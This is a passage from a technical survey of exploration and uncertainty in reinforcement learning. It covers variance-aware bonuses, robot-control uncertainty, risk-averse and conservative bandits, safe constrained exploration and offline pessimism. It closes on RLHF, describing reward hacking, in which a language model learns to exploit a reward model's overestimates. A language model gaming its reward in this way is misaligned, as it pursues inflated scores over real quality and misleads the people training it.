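The formula resembles the variance term in UCB-V, but it divides by the total number of steps t instead of the action's own number of trials. The bonus therefore shrinks at the same rate whether an action has been tried twice or a million times. If the best action has a low estimated mean and variance early on, nothing later raises its score, and the agent can settle permanently on a worse action, much as a greedy learner does. Noise can also mislead the agent. With c = 50, the value Mavrin and colleagues used on Atari, an agent in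 the two-action example would keep choosing B for about 100,000 rounds.

Mavrin and colleagues compared DLTV on 49 Atari games with QR-DQN, an agent that learns the same kind of distribution but chooses actions by the mean alone. Each agent played 40 million frames, with three runs per game. DLTV collected more reward than QR-DQN in 12 of 14 hard games, and its average relative gain was 483%. Games in which the baseline scores almost nothing can easily dominate such an average, but the median score relative to human play also rose. In Venture, an agent whose bonus did not shrink did much worse than DLTV. In a driving simulator, DLTV reached near-optimal safety rewards twice as fast as QR-DQN.

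*Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested the same decaying bonus with a more accurate estimate of the return variance. This improved exploration significantly in a comparison on three games. Part of DLTV's weakness therefore came from errors in its variance estimate, but even a better estimate does not distinguish noise from ignorance.

### Exploring with two critics

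A robot's joints can move by any amount, so an agent can't score every possible action. Actor-critic methods use one network, the actor, to propose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their value. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. It explores by adding random noise to the actor's choice.

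*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) identified two problems with this. An actor that maximizes the lower estimate can settle on an action that wrongly appears best and stop trying the actions that would expose the mistake. Its noise is also symmetric, so half of its exploration may repeat actions that earlier versions of the actor have already tried.

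Their method, optimistic actor-critic (OAC), still trains the actor on a lower estimate but collects data with an upper one. If the critics give values Q₁ and Q₂, the upper estimate is

(Q₁ + Q₂)/2 + β · |Q₁ − Q₂|/2.

OAC shifts the center of the actor's noise in the direction that increases this estimate fastest, adjusted for the noise's spread. Both critics estimate mean returns, so an action gets no bonus merely because its returns are noisy.

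In OAC, disagreement between the two critics affects the direction in which the exploring policy shifts away from the actor, but not how far it shifts. A preset cap fixes that distance, so the shift does not shrink as the critics come to agree. Two critics also give an unreliable estimate of uncertainty. If their errors were independent and Gaussian, half their difference would fall below a tenth of the errors' true standard deviation about 11% of the time. With ten critics, an underestimate this large would occur less than once in 10 million cases. OAC's critics also learn from the same target value, which makes them agree more than independent critics would.

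Ciosek and colleagues tested OAC on five simulated robots. On the humanoid, the hardest of the five, OAC scored about 10% higher than SAC (5,033 ± 147 versus 4,586 ± 117, with 90% confidence intervals). OAC did somewhat better than SAC on the four-legged Ant and equally well on Walker, while results on HalfCheetah varied too much between runs to tell which was better. On Hopper, OAC's final performance matched that of the best available methods.

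A comparison version shifted the noise in the direction that raised the lower estimate, so the agent still moved its exploration but no longer favored uncertain actions. The optimistic version did slightly better or no better than this one on the other bodies, but it did better on the humanoid, so moving the center of the noise does not alone explain the gain there. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) removes the cap on the shift and instead corrects the bias that arises when an actor learns from data collected by a different policy.

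### Why the estimates proved fragile

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, describe earlier methods of this kind, including those of Nikolov and Ciosek and their colleagues, as brittle from one environment to another. Their experiments point to three causes:

- Uncertainty disappeared between clusters of training data. This happened with an ordinary ensemble of ten networks and also with the usual random prior, a small random network.
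- Random priors contaminated the rewards. In many-step learning, the trainable part of the network has to fit the reward plus γg(next state) − g(current state). If g has a standard deviation of 1 and its values in the two states are unrelated, this adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 even when the true reward is always zero.
- The networks stopped adapting. The bonus changes as the agent explores, and in a U-shaped maze a growing share of the network's units became inactive until exploration stalled.

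Diaz-Bone and colleagues address each cause with a new method, DEVOTE. It uses a random prior whose values vary with distance in a controlled way, learns the prior's effects separately from the reward, and regularly moves the exploration networks partway back toward random weights. In their tests, DEVOTE reached more new states and earned higher returns than strong exploration methods, both with and without a learned model of the environment.

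DEVOTE's local bonus is the part of the random prior that the network has not yet learned to cancel. The calculation does not include reward noise, so a noisy reward can't keep the bonus high. In this respect the bonus behaves like a trial count that generalizes to similar states, and it likewise does not account for noisy actions needing more trials.

### Uncertainty in robot control

In residual reinforcement learning, a robot keeps a base policy learned from human demonstrations and learns small corrections to that policy's actions. In *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025) apply a correction only when the base policy's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They measure uncertainty either by the distance from the current state to the nearest demonstration or by disagreement within an ensemble of policies. The threshold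 falls to zero during training, so corrections eventually apply in every state.

In simulated lifting, can-moving and nut-fitting tasks, with five training runs each, the version based on distance had the highest success rates. The same residual learning method without the uncertainty threshold improved on the base policy only in lifting. A competing method that introduced corrections gradually, regardless of uncertainty, was still improving when the new method had leveled off, so the threshold also reduced the training needed. With a different type of base policy, the new method outperformed the baselines on two tasks and did about as well as the best baseline on the third. The distance measure, like a count, does not depend on reward noise.

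In *SentryVLA*, Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) leave the policy unchanged and choose among its proposals. The policy is π₀, a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Because π₀ is partly random, it can propose ten different movements for the same situation. A second model predicts how far each proposal is from what a human demonstrator would do, and the robot executes the one with the smallest predicted deviation.

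The table gives success rates on ten simulated object-handling tasks, with 30 trials per task, and on two real-robot tasks, each averaged over four conditions such as changed lighting or clutter.

| Method | Simulation | Robot, first task | Robot, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ alone | 56% | 46% | 43% |
| Random proposal | 57% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Average of ten proposals | 66% | 57% | 55% |
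| Smallest predicted deviation | 73% | 68% | 67% |

In simulation, choosing by predicted deviation beat π₀ alone by 17 percentage points, more than four times the standard error of the difference. Its lead of 7 points over averaging is less certain, at less than twice the standard error. It did worse than π₀ alone on one task, handling a milk carton, with 47% success against 60%. Generating ten proposals instead of one raised the time per decision from 121 to 231 milliseconds.

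These results do not compare choosing by estimated value with choosing by value plus uncertainty. The averaging method takes the mean of ten movements without estimating the reward from any of them. The winning method also favors the least uncertain action, which is closer to pessimism than to optimism.

Before correction, an uncertainty bound meant to cover 90% of deviations covered 89.4%. A calibration step raised this to 90.0% by adding the same amount to every proposal's bound, so it can't change which one the robot picks. The 90% figure applies to a single proposal considered alone, not to the one selected, because choosing the smallest of ten predictions favors proposals whose deviation the model has underestimated. If errors were independent, at least one of the ten bounds would fail about 65% of the time.

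Deviation from a demonstration is an imperfect measure of error, because a proposal can be far from the recorded movement and still be a good way to do the task. Two human demonstrations differed from each other by 0.272 on average, while π₀ differed from the paired demonstration by 0.158.

Disagreement among π₀'s proposals was an even less reliable sign of failure. Lyu and colleagues measured how well it distinguished failed runs from successful ones on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.70 on the object-handling tasks and 0.62 on a second set, but only 0.51 and 0.52 on two others. Proposals can differ because the model has not learned what to do or because there are several good ways to grasp an object, just as a wide return distribution can reflect either ignorance or noise.

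## Objectives that penalize variability or harm

In most of the problems so far, the goal is to maximize expected reward, and noise matters only because it slows learning. Some decision makers dislike variability itself, so their objective also penalizes reward variance. For example, the treatment that works best on average may harm some patients, so a doctor may prefer one that is slightly less effective but more consistent. Others still want the highest expected reward, but only if harm stays below a limit while the learner explores.

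### The mean-variance score

Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013), in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits*, apply to bandits a measure that Harry Markowitz proposed for investment portfolios in 1952. An arm's score is

σ² − ρμ,

and lower is better. The number ρ is the chooser's risk tolerance. With ρ = 0 only the variance counts, and with a very large ρ the ranking is the same as the ranking by mean.

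Suppose a steady arm has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01, and a noisy arm has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.25.

| Risk tolerance ρ | Steady arm | Noisy arm | Better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.49 | −0.35 | Steady |
| 10 | −4.99 | −5.75 | Noisy |

The arms tie at ρ = 2.4, which is the extra variance of 0.24 divided by the extra mean of 0.1. This value depends on the units of reward. Changing from dollars to cents multiplies the variance by 10,000 but the mean by only 100, so ρ must be 100 times larger to give the same ranking.

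Sani and colleagues apply the score to the rewards within a single run, so it does not measure variability between runs. They imagine one arm that always gives a reward of 0 and another that always gives 1. A learner that alternates between them has a variance of 0.25 within each run, but every run is identical. A learner that picks one arm at random and stays with it has no variance within a run, but its total is either 0 or T. A rule with a good mean-variance score can therefore still have the rare disastrous runs that affect rules tuned for expected reward. Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, suggest that variability within a run matters to someone watching the returns of a security, while a person saving for retirement may care more about the final total.

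### Switching between arms adds variance

If a learner gives a share p of its pulls to one arm and the rest to another, the variance of its reward sequence is approximately

pσ₁² + (1 − p)σ₂² + p(1 − p)Δ²,

where Δ is the difference between the arms' means. The last term comes from switching. It is present even if neither arm has any noise, and Sani and colleagues call it exploration risk. Regret here is the learner's mean-variance score minus that of the best arm. Sani and colleagues state it per round, so the figures below multiply it by T to give a total.

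Their first algorithm, MV-LCB, is an optimistic rule. Since low scores are good, the learner subtracts a bonus and pulls the arm with the lowest value of

measured variance − ρ · average − (5 + ρ)√(ln T / n).

The learner minimizes an objective that includes the measured variance, but the bonus depends only on the number of pulls n. The constant 5 + ρ allows for errors in both the variance and the mean when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Sani and colleagues also ran the rule on Gaussian arms.

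The bonus is so large that, with ρ = 1 and T = 10,000, an arm needs about 68,000 pulls before its bonus shrinks to 0.07, half the gap between the two arms' scores in the table. If the measured scores equal the true ones, the learner still gives the noisy arm about 27% of the 10,000 rounds. This adds about 370 to its regret directly and about 20 more through switching. The switching part is small because the means differ by only 0.1.

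Switching between two arms adds more regret when they have equal scores but different means. With ρ = 0, if one arm always returns 0 and the other always returns 1, both have zero variance, so the MV-LCB learner pulls them equally often. The variance of its reward sequence stays at 0.25, and its regret after 10,000 rounds is 2,500. More exploration does not help, because the arms are equally good under this objective and the regret comes only from using both.

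The second algorithm, ExpExp, is explore-then-commit with the mean-variance score in place of the average. It explores for K(T/14)^(2/3) rounds in total, or about 160 for two arms and T = 10,000. On the arms that pay 0 and 1, it pulls one arm 80 times and the other 9,920 times, so its regret is about 79 instead of 2,500. Sani and colleagues proved that its expected regret never exceeds 2K · T^(2/3), but this bound is loose in the example, where it equals 1,857. They also searched a grid of two-armed problems for the worst case at each horizon. As the horizon grew, the worst per-round regret kept falling for ExpExp but leveled off for MV-LCB.

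### The best possible rates

Vakili and Zhao showed that on a fixed problem with a unique best arm, this kind of regret must grow as ln T, as it does for expected reward. They also proved that a version of MV-LCB, which they call MV-UCB, reaches this rate. The original analysis of MV-LCB guaranteed only √T because it bounded a simplified form of regret that could differ from the actual regret by that much.

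In the worst case, however, regret grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T for expected reward. At T = 10,000, these are 464 and 100 before constants. A rough calculation shows why. Telling two arms apart takes about 1/g² pulls of each. Each pull of the wrong arm adds g to the regret directly and about Δ² through switching, and the Δ² term remains even when g is tiny. Learning which arm is better therefore adds about Δ²/g², while playing the wrong arm throughout adds gT. With Δ fixed, the two are equal when g is about T^(−1/3), and both are then of order T^(2/3). For expected reward, each pull of the wrong arm adds only g, so learning adds about 1/g. This equals gT when g is about 1/√T, and both are then of order √T.

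Explore-then-commit's worst-case rate of T^(2/3) is therefore the best possible for this objective, although better rates are possible when only the mean matters. The same schedule does not give the ln T rate on fixed problems, and Vakili and Zhao leave open whether one rule with fixed settings can achieve both rates.

They also point out that the best policy may switch arms, even if the learner knows every distribution. Variance is measured around the run's own average, so the best next choice depends on the rewards so far. Their example has two Gaussian arms, two rounds and ρ = 1. Arm 1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, for a score of 1. Arm 2 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.1, for a score of 1.1. Playing arm 1 twice gives a total of 1. Playing arm 1 first and switching to arm 2 only if the first reward is at least 0.5 reduces the total to about 0.66.

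That comparison omits the simpler option of playing arm 2 twice, which gives 0.1 because the squared deviations of two rewards from their own average have an expected sum of σ², not 2σ². The conclusion still holds, since starting with arm 2 and switching to arm 1 if the first reward is below 0.05 gives about −0.12, which is better than playing either arm twice. Switching after a low first reward helps because arm 1 has the lower mean, which keeps the two rewards closer together.

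This complication matters little over long runs. Vakili and Zhao prove that when one arm has the best score, always playing it does worse than the best policy by at most a constant that does not depend on T. The usual comparison with the best single arm therefore gives the right growth rates.

### Other learners for the same objective

Thompson sampling needs only a small change. For Gaussian arms, the learner can draw a variance and a mean for each arm from its normal-gamma belief, then pull the arm whose draws give the lowest σ² − ρμ. Hu, Charpentier and colleagues (2022), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem Under the Mean-Variance Setting*, report that Zhu and Tan proved total regret of order ln T for such methods in 2020, for Gaussian rewards and for rewards of 0 or 1.

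Overestimating an arm's variance also becomes the more dangerous error, because a learner with a low ρ may never return to the best arm if that arm's first rewards happen to be widely scattered. An arm whose first rewards happen to be almost identical looks safer than it is, so the learner pulls it again and corrects its estimate.

Hu and colleagues propose another optimistic rule, RALCB, which does not require a known horizon. Its expected regret has the same ln T rate, and the arms' rewards may depend on each other, as the returns of two shares in one market do. In their simulations, it consistently did better than MV-LCB. But its bonus depends on θ, a bound on the noise that the designer must supply, so the comparison partly tests how well the designer knows the noise level. With equal weight on variance and mean, at round 10,000 and after 1,000 pulls of an arm, RALCB's bonus is about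 three times as large as MV-LCB's if θ is 0.5 and about a sixth as large if θ is 0.1.

### What variance misses

Variance counts unusually good rewards as risk. Suppose one arm pays 0.45 in 90% of rounds and 0.95 in the rest, while another pays 0.55 in 90% of rounds and 0.05 in the rest. Both have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0225, so they have the same mean-variance score for every ρ, although only the second ever pays far below its mean.

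Minimizing the score can even lead the learner to choose an arm that never pays more than another. With ρ = 0.5, an arm that always pays 0 has a score of 0. An arm that pays 1 in a tenth of rounds and 0 otherwise has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09, so its score is 0.09 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04. The learner would choose the first arm because its score is lower. Sani and colleagues mention both problems and add that expected utility theory justifies the mean-variance score only for Gaussian rewards.

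One alternative is value at risk, the reward level that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest. It does not depend on how bad those outcomes are. If an arm causes a loss in 4% of rounds, its value at risk for α = 5% is the same whether the loss is 1 or 1,000. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction α. For α = 10%, it is 0.45 for the arm with the occasional high reward and 0.05 for the arm with the occasional low one. CVaR also satisfies the standard axioms for a coherent risk measure, one of which is that an option that is never worse does not count as riskier. Variance and value at risk each violate at least one of these axioms.

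CVaR is harder to estimate because only the tail of the data determines it. For α = 5%, 1,000 pulls provide about 50 relevant rewards, and an arm may look safe only because its worst outcomes have not occurred yet. Hu and colleagues list regret of order ln T for a CVaR rule by Galichet and colleagues (2014). Vakili and Zhao explain that this guarantee is for lost expected reward and assumes that the arm with the best mean also has the best CVaR. It therefore does not cover problems in which these are different arms.

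Changing the period over which risk is measured can also reverse the choice. For a single round and α = 10%, the arm that pays 0.55 or 0.05 has a CVaR of 0.05, while an arm that always pays 0.48 has a CVaR of 0.48, so the constant arm is much safer. Over 1,000 independent rounds, the bad outcomes average out, and the CVaR of the first arm's average reward is about 0.49. The constant arm is then worse on both mean and CVaR.

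### Staying close to a baseline

A company testing new prices may accept some variability but not a large fall in revenue during the test. Yifan Wu and colleagues formalized this problem in 2016 as the conservative bandit. One arm is a baseline, such as the current price, with a known mean reward μ₀. After every round t, the total expected reward from the arms pulled so far must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t, where α is the fraction of the baseline reward the company is willing to give up.

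In each round, the learner finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. It then uses lower confidence bounds to calculate the smallest plausible total reward if it pulls that arm. If this total meets the limit, the learner pulls the arm, and otherwise it plays the baseline. With ordinary confidence intervals, both steps measure uncertainty by the number of times each arm has been pulled.

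For μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, each baseline round adds 0.05 to the amount the learner can risk. An untried arm might give no reward, so its first trial puts 0.45 at risk, and the learner must play nine baseline rounds before it. Suppose the new arm's mean is 0.6, its observed average stays at 0.6, and T = 10,000. With the count-based radius √(2 ln T / n), the amount at risk peaks at about 31, after roughly 200 trials of the new arm. The learner needs about 610 baseline rounds to cover this, and each gives 0.1 less reward on average than the new arm, so the regret is about 61. Without the limit, an optimistic learner would have pulled the new arm from the start and had no regret.

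A stricter limit leads to much higher regret. With α = 0.01, the learner needs about 8,800 baseline rounds and has a regret of about 880, compared with 1,000 if it never tried the new arm. Wu and colleagues proved that, for K arms, the limit adds at most order K ln T/(αμ₀) to the worst-case regret, and that additional regret of order K/(αμ₀) is unavoidable. The added regret therefore grows at most logarithmically with the horizon T.

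### Limits on every step

A constrained Markov decision process gives each action a cost as well as a reward. The usual constraint limits the expected total cost, so harmless steps can offset a dangerous one. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the mean cost of every action to a threshold τ. An action is safe if its mean cost is at most τ and every state it can lead to also has a safe action. The total violation is the sum of the amounts by which mean costs exceed τ, so lower costs elsewhere do not reduce it.

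Their algorithm, SVAE (safe variance-adaptive exploration), does the following before each episode:

1. For each action with n trials, it computes a lower bound on the mean cost, the average minus √(2L/n), where L is a logarithmic factor. It removes the action if this bound is above τ.
2. It removes any action that has ever led to a state with no remaining actions.
3. It plans with the actions that are left, adding a bonus to each action's estimated reward that depends on the measured variances of the reward and of the next state's value.

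The reward bonus is variance-aware, but the cost bound is count-based because measured variance can be zero when a serious risk remains. If an action causes harm with probability 0.01, 50 trials show no harm with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The measured cost and its variance are then both zero, which wrongly suggests that the action is harmless. A safe action can also appear unsafe. An action that costs 0 or 1 with equal probability is safe when τ is 0.6, but it costs 1 in each of its first three trials with probability 1/8. A bound without a correction would then remove it permanently.

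Zuo and colleagues prove that when the measured variance is zero, any valid variance-based bound on cost needs an extra margin of order ln(1/δ)/n, where n is the number of trials and δ is the allowed probability of error. Measured variance can still be useful for safety, because an empirical Bernstein bound already contains such a margin in its range term. Suppose a designer wants 95% confidence that the mean cost is below 0.01, and every trial so far has been harmless. A Hoeffding bound requires about 15,000 trials, and the empirical Bernstein bound behind UCB-V requires about 1,230. If each trial causes a cost of either 0 or 1, an exact calculation requires only 299. Variance can therefore speed up a safety check, but only if the bound also allows for harm that has not yet appeared, so leaving variance out of the cost bound is a cautious design choice rather than a mathematical requirement.

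SVAE keeps every action that might still be safe and tries actions without certifying them first, so it causes harm while it learns. In return, the designer only needs to know in advance that a safe policy exists, not what it is. With S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, the total violation is at most of order H√(SAK) + S²AH². If every unsafe cost exceeds τ by a fixed amount, the violation grows only logarithmically with K.

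The regret bound has a term for learning about rewards and a term for identifying unsafe actions. The reward term grows with the square root of the variance of returns under safe policies. A safety limit can reduce this variance by excluding actions with random outcomes. If safe policies have no variance, the reward term vanishes and only the identification term remains. The difficulty of identifying an action whose own cost is too high is 1/(excess cost)². If an action is dangerous only because of where it can lead, the difficulty is also divided by the probability of reaching the dangerous state.

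In a small experiment, one action gave a higher reward than the safe alternative but sometimes led to a dangerous state with no safe choices. When the probability of reaching that state fell from 0.40 to 0.05, the number of times the learner took the action before excluding it rose from 117 to 932. The learner visited the dangerous state an average of 46.5 times in both cases, because it needed the same amount of evidence about the state's costs.

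### How much the measured variance helped

In a navigation test with 25 cells, 20 steps and 10,000 episodes, Zuo and colleagues compared SVAE with SUCBVI, using the same safety filter for both. They counted regret only in episodes where the learner's policy earned less than the best safe policy. SVAE's regret was 1,428 and SUCBVI's was 2,590, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors across eight environments. SVAE's total violation was 8% lower.

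Ordinary regret would be misleading here, because an unsafe policy can earn more than the best safe one. SVAE's ordinary regret was −2,406. In the last 500 episodes, its average return was still slightly above the best safe value, and it violated the limit by 0.05 per episode, down from 0.38 in the first 500.

The proofs do little to explain these results. The violation bound for this problem is over a million before constants and logarithms, although no learner's violation could exceed 80,000. Zuo and colleagues also multiplied SVAE's reward bonus by 0.0003 and its cost margin by 0.3. After 1,000 trials of an action at the first step, the part of the bonus that does not depend on variance would be about 8.2 with the published constants, but it was 0.0025 in the test. The learner therefore chose almost greedily among the remaining actions. Zuo and colleagues tuned the multipliers on separate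 environments where the true safe actions were known, and a designer would not have such environments in a real application.

A more direct test replaced the measured variance of the next state's value with the largest possible variance and left everything else unchanged. Measuring the variance prevented only 1.1 to 1.2 bad choices over 10,000 episodes in these problems, which had only two steps. In the two versions with random returns, SVAE still took the inferior safe action about 30 times.

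### Falling back on a safe policy

If harm during learning is unacceptable, the designer has to supply more knowledge at the start. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a safe, cautious policy is already available, for example one trained in a simulator or on past data. Its algorithm, SOOPER, must keep the expected total discounted cost of every episode below a budget d.

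Before each action, the learner adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum is below d, it takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the cautious policy. For example, with a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 10, it would take the action if the estimated further cost were 12 but not if it were 16.

The pessimistic estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty about how the environment responds. The learner measures this uncertainty by how much the models in a learned ensemble disagree, so the penalty covers the learner's ignorance but not noise in the environment. The theoretical penalty is smaller when the noise is larger, because an error in the predicted next state then changes the range of likely outcomes less.

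The learner plans its exploration in simulation, where it receives a bonus for the same disagreement. A simulated episode ends whenever the safety rule would switch to the cautious policy, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would still earn. This gives the learner a reason to find safe behavior that earns more. Uncertainty about an action raises its simulated reward but also makes the safety rule more likely to block it in the real environment.

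| Method | Needed in advance | Limit while learning | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative bandit | Baseline arm with a known mean | Total expected reward near the baseline's after every round | Extra regret of order K ln T/(αμ₀) |
| SVAE | Cost threshold, existence of a safe policy | Violations allowed, but their total is bounded | Extra regret from identifying unsafe actions |
| SOOPER | A safe policy and a reliable model of uncertainty | Expected cost within budget in every episode | Lower reward whenever the safe policy takes over |

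Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the budget in all N episodes and has regret of order Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment and grows with N. The bound is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which is true for very smooth dynamics but not for all dynamics.

The guarantee also assumes Gaussian noise and a set of plausible models that contains the true one. The second assumption may fail when harm is rare. If a dangerous outcome has never appeared in the data, every network in an ensemble may predict that it cannot happen, just as 50 harmless trials give a measured variance of zero. The constraint also limits only the expected cost of an episode, so it can permit an occasional severe outcome. Wendl and colleagues leave it to future work to limit the probability of reaching particular states.

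SOOPER stayed within the budget on five simulated tasks where the cautious policy had been trained under different dynamics. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every competing method that also stayed within the budget. SOOPER was then trained on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. Across five runs, it earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout. Even five runs without a failure would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability as high as 45% per run.

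## Choosing from fixed data and uncertain reward models

SOOPER combines pessimism with continued learning, but often the data are already fixed. A hospital may have to choose a treatment using only past records, or a company set next year's price using only last year's sales. Optimism is then no longer useful, because a bad result can't improve later choices.

A pessimistic learner follows the lower-confidence-bound (LCB) rule. It picks the arm with the highest value of

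average − b,

where b is half the width of the arm's confidence interval. The interval can be count-based or variance-aware.

### Why the highest estimate disappoints

Suppose there are 21 arms, all with Gaussian rewards of standard deviation 0.5. One arm has a mean of 0.6 and 1,000 records. The other twenty have a mean of 0.5 and ten records each, so each of their averages has a standard error of 0.16. The highest of those twenty averages is typically about 0.80, so the greedy rule picks one of the twenty more than 99% of the time and typically overestimates its mean by about 0.30.

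Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Each average is unbiased, but picking the highest favors arms whose averages are too high by chance, and chance affects an average most when there are few records. When data keep coming, a greedy learner corrects an overestimate by pulling the arm again. With fixed data, it can't do this, so the overestimate remains. An upper confidence bound makes the problem worse because it adds the most to the arms with the fewest records. A lower confidence bound (LCB) learner that subtracts two standard errors picks one of the twenty only about 14% of the time.

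A learner can also use a prior instead of a penalty. With a Gaussian prior on each arm's mean, centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would shrink an average of 0.80 from ten records to about 0.59. The estimate for the well-sampled arm would stay at almost 0.60, so the learner would choose correctly. If the prior is right, picking the arm with the highest posterior mean maximizes expected reward and a further penalty cannot raise it, so pessimism is better suited to cases where no reliable prior is available.

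### Three rules with nearly the same worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study rules that pick the arm with the highest value of

average + α/√n,

where n is the arm's number of records. With α = 0 this is the greedy rule, which uses the mean alone. A positive α gives a count-based optimistic rule, and a negative α gives a count-based pessimistic one. None of them measures variance. Rewards have noise of at most unit scale and means between 0 and 1, and regret is the gap of the one arm the learner finally picks.

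For k arms and a failure probability δ, the confidence interval for an arm with n records has half-width β/√n, where β = √(2 ln(k/δ)). Xiao and colleagues let α take any value from −β to β. If every interval contains its arm's true mean, the best arm's average is at most β/√n too low and the chosen arm's average is at most β/√n too high. The adjustments α/√n can add up to the same amount of error to each comparison. Regret is therefore at most 4β/√m, where m is the number of records for the least-sampled arm, whatever the sign of α.

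If the least-sampled arm has m records, no rule can guarantee regret below order 1/√m on every problem, because that arm might or might not be the best one. Greedy, UCB and LCB are therefore all minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning their worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible. This guarantee is weak because, with ten arms and δ = 0.1, the bound is above 1, the largest possible regret, unless every arm has at least about 150 records.

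The rules behave very differently on particular datasets. In this example, a good arm has a mean of 0.8 and a bad arm has a mean of 0.2, both with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. One arm has 10,000 records and the other has four. The table shows each rule's chance of picking the bad arm when UCB and LCB use two standard errors.

| Arm with 10,000 records | LCB | Greedy | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
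| Good arm | 0.08% | 12% | 78% |
| Bad arm | 78% | 12% | 0.08% |

Xiao and colleagues give an example of the same pattern, with a group of good arms and a group of bad ones. If the well-sampled arms include a good one and no bad ones, LCB picks a good arm, while UCB tends to pick one of the barely sampled bad arms. If the well-sampled arms are exactly the bad ones, LCB picks a bad arm and UCB picks a good one.

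LCB's regret bound is generally small only if at least one good arm has many records. For UCB, every arm that is clearly worse than some good arm must have many records. The bound for greedy is small only when both conditions hold. If the arms with many records are chosen at random, LCB's condition is much easier to meet. When five of ten arms are randomly chosen to be well sampled, LCB has a smaller regret bound than UCB with probability at least 99.6%. With two arms, the guaranteed probability is only 50%. These probabilities are for upper bounds on regret, but in simulations the share of problems on which LCB performed best also approached 100% as the number of arms grew.

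Treatments in real records are rarely assigned at random. If doctors mostly gave treatments that worked, the good treatments have the most records, which suits the lower confidence bound (LCB). A dataset with years of records on an inferior standard treatment and only a few trials of a better one suits the upper confidence bound (UCB).

### What justifies pessimism

A learner that keeps collecting data can use one rule to come close to the Lai-Robbins lower bound on every problem in a family, because it can take more samples from any arm it is unsure about. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule has a similar guarantee when the data are fixed. For any rule, there are two-armed Gaussian problems on which some other minimax-optimal rule has far lower regret, and the ratio of their regrets is unbounded as the data grow. A rule that favors one arm does better when that arm is best and worse when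 it isn't, and the learner can't collect more data to correct for this.

The case for LCB rests on a short inequality. Suppose every arm's interval contains its true mean. The chosen arm's mean is then at least its lower bound, which is at least the best arm's lower bound, since the learner picked the highest. The best arm's lower bound is at most 2b below its true mean. So

regret ≤ 2b, with b taken from the best arm.

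The regret bound for LCB depends on uncertainty about the best arm, but not about the others. Xiao and colleagues turn this into a criterion by dividing the regret on each problem by the error in estimating the best arm's mean when that arm is known. For LCB, this ratio is at most of order √(ln N), where N is the total number of records. For greedy and UCB, it exceeds any given multiple of √(ln N) on some datasets.

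Regret counts less under this criterion when the best arm has few records, which is where LCB fails. As Xiao and colleagues say, the criterion therefore describes when pessimism works and does not show that a learner should always be pessimistic.

The inequality holds for any valid interval, so using the measured variance can help here too. For rewards between 0 and 1 and 1,000 records, a count-based interval with 97% confidence guarantees a regret of at most 0.092. The empirical Bernstein interval behind UCB-V lowers this bound to 0.047 if the best arm's variance is 0.01, but raises it to 0.12 if the variance is 0.25.

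### Pessimism over many steps

In a many-step problem, overestimating one state's value also raises the estimated value of every earlier action that leads to it. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) counters this with pessimistic value iteration, which plans backwards as UCBVI does but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty where UCBVI adds a bonus.

*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a basic count-based version for a table of S states and A actions. With H steps and n records of an action, the penalty is

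C · H · ln(HSA/δ) / √n,

where C is a constant. This has the same form as UCBVI's count-based bonus. An action with no records gets the penalty for n = 1, which is usually enough to rule it out.

As in the bandit case, if the penalties are large enough to cover the errors, the learned policy falls short of the optimal one by at most twice the total penalty along the optimal policy's path. Suppose H is 10 and the optimal policy's actions have 10,000 records each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each penalty is 0.1 and the shortfall is at most 2, out of a possible reward of 10. States that the optimal policy never visits do not affect this bound, but if any step on its path has no records, the bound guarantees nothing.

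The bound from Jin and colleagues likewise does not require the data to cover every action. In linear Markov decision processes, it matches the lower bound up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps, and they conclude that pessimism is minimax optimal. Xiao and colleagues see their result as a challenge to such claims, because greedy and optimistic rules are also minimax optimal in bandits. The two results use different criteria. Pessimism has no advantage in the worst case over all problems with given counts, but it does under a bound that shrinks when the data cover the optimal policy.

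### Reward models that disagree

Language-model training poses a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then learns to produce responses with high predicted reward. The reward model usually stays fixed during this stage, so its overestimates persist, and training pushes the language model toward the responses it overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking or over-optimization when the predicted reward keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls.

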